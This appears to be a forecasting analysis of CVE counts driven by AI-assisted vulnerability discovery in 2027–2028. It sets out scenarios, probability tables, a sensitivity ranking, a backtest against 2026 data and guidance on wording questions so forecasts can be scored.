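**Reachable stock** ranges from 250,000 to two million. At 250,000, the 6% limit allows 15,000 discoveries a month, so searchers would already be finding all they can. Evidence on old flaws favours a larger stock. Among the flaws Lbath and colleagues could date, people reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. If the stock were nearly empty, reports of old flaws should be falling. But outside the Linux kernel, they could date only 2% to 3% of flaws.

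**Spending on searches** could stay flat or triple each year. We have no direct measure of total spending, but the catalogue credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times the 3,987 credited a year earlier. Tripling would be slightly faster than that growth in finders.

**Processing capacity** could grow between 1.3-fold and 2.8-fold a year. From 2019 to 2025, the number of CVEs that software makers issued for their own products never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year, but in 2026 it grew 2.8-fold. CVEs from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, grew 1.6-fold that year.

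The higher figure for capacity is possible because large companies have coped well so far. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Thomas Mosk (2026) compared the companies with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic excludes. Mosk found that access more than doubled the number of flaws companies disclosed without slowing their fixes. Volunteer projects may not cope as well. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of reports sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected reports carefully.

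The model keeps other CVEs at 6,000 a month, and Mosk's results offer some support for this. Outside researchers without access to Mythos Preview shifted to other software, reporting 57% fewer flaws in the Glasswing companies' software but about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

### Scenario 1: early depletion

Suppose the reachable stock is 250,000, spending stays at $21 million a month, and capacity grows 1.3-fold a year. Spending could pay for $21 million / $1,125, or 18,700 confirmed vulnerabilities, in September 2027, but the stock can't supply that many. Searchers find 6% of the remaining stock each month, and 2,500 more flaws come within reach. After t months, the monthly yield is:

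2,500 + 12,500 × 0.94^t

This gives 9,700 in September 2027 (t = 9) and 5,900 in September 2028 (t = 21). Capacity is well above both, so the totals are 9,700 + 6,000 = 15,700 CVEs in December 2027 and 5,900 + 6,000 = 11,900 in December 2028.

### Scenario 2: capacity-limited growth

Now suppose the stock is two million, spending doubles each year and capacity grows 1.6-fold. In September 2027, spending is $21 million × 2^(9/12) = $35.3 million, which pays for 31,400 confirmed vulnerabilities. By then searchers have found about 195,000 flaws and another 180,000 have become findable, leaving a stock of 1,985,000 that could yield 119,000 in a month.

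People can process only 12,000 × 1.6 = 19,200 in December 2027, so the total is 25,200. In December 2028, they can process 12,000 × 1.6² = 30,700, so the total is 36,700.

About 360,000 confirmed vulnerabilities would then be waiting, which is nearly a year's work. This backlog is a weakness of the scenario, because companies would probably not keep doubling their spending on searches if nobody had time to deal with the results. Searchers might also stop requesting CVE numbers for minor flaws.

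### Scenario 3: continued rapid growth

In this scenario the stock is also two million, but spending triples each year and capacity grows 2.8-fold. Spending in September 2027 is $21 million × 3^(9/12) = $47.9 million, which pays for 42,500 confirmed vulnerabilities. Capacity in December is 12,000 × 2.8 = 33,600, so the total is 39,600.

By June 2028, searchers would be finding flaws as fast as the stock allows, and confirmations would start to fall, but publications would keep rising because of the queue. Capacity in December 2028 would be 12,000 × 2.8² = 94,100, so the total would be 100,100, with about 200,000 vulnerabilities still waiting. The CVE count could therefore keep growing for at least six months after discoveries peaked.

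| Scenario and month | Spending pays for | Stock yields | Capacity | AI-assisted CVEs | All CVEs | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early depletion, December 2027 | 18,700 | 9,700 | 15,600 | 9,700 | 15,700 | 7,900 |
| Early depletion, December 2028 | 20,400 | 5,900 | 20,300 | 5,900 | 11,900 | 6,000 |
| Capacity-limited, December 2027 | 31,400 | 119,000 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 25,200 | 12,600 |
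| Capacity-limited, December 2028 | 68,800 | 100,000 | 30,700 | 30,700 | 36,700 | 18,400 |
| Rapid growth, December 2027 | 42,500 | 117,000 | 33,600 | 33,600 | 39,600 | 19,800 |
| Rapid growth, December 2028 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 94,100 | 94,100 | 100,100 | 50,000 |

Adding up the months gives yearly totals:

| Scenario | CVEs in 2027 | CVEs in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Early depletion | 220,000 | 160,000 |
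| Capacity-limited growth | 260,000 | 370,000 |
| Continued rapid growth | 330,000 | 810,000 |

Even with early depletion, 2027 would have far more CVEs than 2026, which will probably end near 123,000. The catalogue was growing by about 4,300 entries a month at the start of 2026 and will be growing by about 17,000 a month at the start of 2027. At that rate, 2027 would total just over 200,000.

Exploitation should grow more slowly than the number of CVEs. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 990 a year. The capacity-limited CVE total for 2028 is 5.3 times the annualized CVE count from that same half. If exploitation grows with the square root of the number of CVEs, VulnCheck would list about 990 × √5.3 ≈ 2,300 newly exploited flaws in 2028. Replacing the square root with the range of exponents from 0.25 to 0.9 gives 1,500 to 4,400.

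### From scenarios to probabilities

Forecasters often use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how likely a total of 30,000 is, which three scenarios alone can't show. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, runs the model and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. Values near the middle of a range can have a higher chance of being picked than those at the ends. If 10,000 results are sorted from lowest to highest, the 5,000th is the median, and the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% interval.

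A smaller version is possible without random numbers. Give each of the three main inputs a low, middle and high value, and run the model for all 27 combinations:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable stock | 250,000 (20%) | 700,000 (50%) | 2,000,000 (30%) |
| Yearly growth in spending | None (25%) | 2 times (50%) | 3 times (25%) |
| Yearly growth in capacity | 1.3 times (25%) | 1.6 times (50%) | 2.8 times (25%) |

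The percentages are judgements. The 20% for a small stock matches the earlier estimated chance that depletion causes a fall in the catalogue before the end of 2028. The probability of each combination is the product of its three percentages, so a large stock with the fastest growth in both spending and capacity has a probability of 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2%.

| CVEs in the month | Chance for December 2027 | Chance for December 2028 |
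|---|---|---|
| Under 17,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 17,000 to 30,000 | 65% | 44% |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | 15% | 30% |
| Over 50,000 | 0% | 6% |

The median projections are 25,200 for 2027 and about 26,000 for 2028. The median rises little in 2028 because, if spending doubles each year, a stock of 700,000 vulnerabilities starts to limit discoveries around the end of 2027.

These ranges are too narrow. The 0% means only that none of the 27 combinations produces more than 50,000 CVEs in December 2027, and a count that high is still possible. A full simulation would include values between and beyond the ones in the table and would vary the other inputs too.

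The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, but companies that spend more on searching will probably hire more people to fix what they find. If spending and capacity always rose together, the chance of about 100,000 CVEs in December 2028 would increase from 2% to 7.5%.

### Which inputs matter most?

Changing one input at a time in the capacity-limited scenario shows how the inputs rank. With no changes, the totals are 25,200 for December 2027 and 36,700 for December 2028.

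| Input | Range | All CVEs, December 2027 | All CVEs, December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in capacity | 1.3 to 2.8 times | 21,600 to 37,400 | 26,300 to 74,800 |
| Reachable stock | 250,000 to 2 million | 15,700 to 25,200 | 11,900 to 36,700 |
| Yearly growth in spending | None to 3 times | No change | 26,500 to 36,700 |
| Current capacity | 11,000 to 14,000 a month | 23,600 to 28,400 | 34,200 to 41,800 |
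| Other CVEs | 4,000 to 9,000 a month | 23,200 to 28,200 | 34,700 to 39,700 |
| Price of model runs | Constant to 4.7 times cheaper each year | No change | No change |
| Delay before publication | 1 to 5 months | No change | No change |

Cheaper runs make no difference here because people already confirm more vulnerabilities than they can publish. Benchmark scores and time horizons affect the projection mainly through the reachable stock, since better models can find flaws that earlier ones couldn't. The stock is therefore especially important to measure, but it has the weakest evidence of any input.

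The ranking depends on the scenario. With a stock of 250,000, faster growth in capacity would change nothing. If capacity grew 2.8-fold a year and the stock were two million, spending would matter much more, with totals for December 2028 ranging from 26,500 to 100,100. Forecasters therefore have to work out which limit applies before deciding what to measure more carefully.

### Testing the model on 2026

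A fair test makes a forecast using only information available at the end of June 2026, then compares it with the autumn counts. The June count was 7,815 CVEs. Subtracting 5,900 for ordinary growth and extra cataloguing leaves about 1,900 AI-assisted CVEs.

Private reports to GitHub can serve as a rough measure of discoveries. They rose from 550 a week in January to 3,000 in May, or about 1.53-fold each month. If publication lags reports by three months, June's CVEs came from March's reports, and May's reports should appear in August. If reports stopped growing after May, AI-assisted CVEs would rise from 1,900 in June to 1,900 × 1.53², or about 4,400, in August and then level off. If reports kept growing at the same rate until August, November's figure would be 1,900 × 1.53^5, or about 15,800.

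| Forecast from data to June | CVEs in November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 7,800 | −55% |
| Straight line from January to June | 11,400 | −34% |
| Exponential from January to June | 14,300 | −17% |
| Model, reports stop growing after May | 10,300 | −40% |
| Model, reports keep growing | 21,700 | +26% |
| Actual count | 17,223 | – |

The actual count falls between the model's two forecasts, but the exponential curve came closer than either. This suggests that the model is more useful for setting a range than for predicting a single number. No data available in June showed where capacity would start to limit publications, so the test covers only part of the model.

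The exponential curve's average monthly error from July to November was 19%. For comparison, Gamblin calculated an average error of 30.6% for FIRST's February forecasts over their first four months.

One test is too few to choose between methods, especially since this one comes after the surge. Forecasters should repeat it with data up to March, April, May and so on, keeping the model's rules fixed. They should also save each forecast with the data available at the time, although later corrections to this catalogue are small. Epoch AI's 21 November version had 17,004 entries for October, and its version two weeks later had 17,001.

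### What others expect

Few published outlooks for 2027 and 2028 include numbers. The clearest exception is FIRST's February forecast, which SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* also covers. Even its upper bound for 2028 is below the total the current monthly rate would produce.

Several organisations expect more growth without saying how much. Kelli Vanderlee of Google told Greig that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation would continue to increase in the short to medium term. The security company Kaspersky predicts that the flow of vulnerabilities will not end in 2027 (Williams, *The main AI and cybersecurity trends for 2027*, 2026). In the spring, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "patch wave", in which AI exposes decades of hidden flaws and organisations have to install many critical updates at once (eWeek, *‘Patch Wave’ Warning*, 2026).

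The trade press has focused on the shortage of people to handle the results. *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (Lojo, 2026) predicts an outcome close to the capacity-limited scenario. But the organisations that install patches are different from the maintainers who write them, and only a shortage of maintainers directly limits the CVE count.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites an NCSC assessment that AI will make cyber threats more frequent and intense through 2027. Koch expects capable attackers to use AI for vulnerability research and exploit development in 18 to 36 months. That timing already looks late, since Google reported in May 2026 what it believed was the first AI-developed zero-day exploit.

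Some practitioners think the surge will pass once AI has searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues turned that view into a scenario in which AI-credited discoveries peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. They based the decline on what happened after earlier advances such as fuzzing. If AI-assisted CVEs peaked at 19,200 in December 2027, they would fall to between 8,400 and 13,600 a year later. With other CVEs, the total would be 14,400 to 19,600, about half the capacity-limited forecast.

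The programmer Alex Gaynor and curl's Daniel Stenberg disagree, arguing that fixing bugs one at a time won't lead to software without bugs. The records don't yet show who is right. Lbath and colleagues found that CVEs crediting an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year (interval 5.3 to 14.8) between July 2025 and September 2026, but such fast growth is weak evidence of when a peak will come.

Other sceptics accept that the counts may keep rising but doubt that the danger will rise with them. Trend Micro notes that only about 5% of published CVEs are ever exploited, and that CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 245 entries in 2025. Mosk's results strengthen this case, since disclosures more than doubled at companies with early access to Mythos Preview but the number of exploited flaws didn't change.

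That is encouraging, but these companies are among the best defended in the world. Mosk's data also can't show when customers installed the fixes. The result is therefore a good reason to lower the exploitation forecast for large software makers, but a weaker one for small website plugins or routers.

Forecasters on Metaculus also expected little change in exploitation in July 2026. The 131 forecasters gave a 51% chance that CISA would add 22 or fewer entries to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that month. The 2025 average was 20 a month.

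### Wording a question that can be scored

A forecast is useful for comparing methods only if everyone can agree afterwards whether it was right. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2 November 2026), Schneier quoted a comment that people were on pace to find "another ~100,000 bugs this year alone". The comment was correct by mid-November if it meant 100,000 in 2026 as a whole, but wrong by a factor of about three if it meant 100,000 more before the end of the year.

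"How much will CVEs increase?" is just as unclear. The catalogue gained 47,801 entries in 2025, about 8,100 more than in 2024. Either number could answer the question, and changing the wording after people have forecast would be unfair to them.

A better example comes from Wes (2026), in *[FORECAST] The Patch Deadline Is Becoming an Attacker's Watchlist*. The post gives a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2026, public reports will document at least two separate attacks on US federal systems that exploit certain flaws after CISA's deadline for fixing them. It includes a probability, a threshold, a standard of evidence and an end date. Its weakness is that unreported attacks don't count, so the forecast could be judged wrong even if the attacks happened.

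The Metaculus question about CISA's catalogue avoids most of that problem by counting entries in a named public list. It also divides the possible answers into five non-overlapping ranges, so forecasters can say how unsure they are.

For the CVE catalogue in 2027, a good question would be:

*Will the CVE Program's public list contain at least 250,000 entries with the status "published" and a publication date from 1 January to 31 December 2027, UTC, in its last release before 1 February 2028?*

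This wording excludes reserved and rejected entries and leaves a month for corrections. The question should also cover what happens if the CVE Program changes its rules, for example by requiring a separate number for each memory error. The simplest approach is to count whatever the list contains, because forecasters can estimate the risk of a rule change. If the program closes or stops publishing the list, the question should be cancelled.

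A question about AI-found CVEs is harder to word. Forecasters could count entries that credit a system on a fixed list of AI tools, but only 2.4% to 2.8% of entries in each quarter of 2026 named one. If more researchers started crediting their tools, the count would rise even if AI found no more vulnerabilities than before.

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

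The 27 combinations give a 60% chance of at least 250,000 CVEs in 2027. The Brier score for that forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The forecast would score 0.16 if the total reached 250,000 and 0.36 if it didn't, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. None of the combinations gives fewer than 200,000, but a forecaster shouldn't put the chance of reaching that number at 100%, because the total could still fall short if CNAs stopped assigning CVE numbers to minor flaws, which the model doesn't include. A 90% forecast would score 0.01 if the total reached 200,000 and 0.81 if it didn't.
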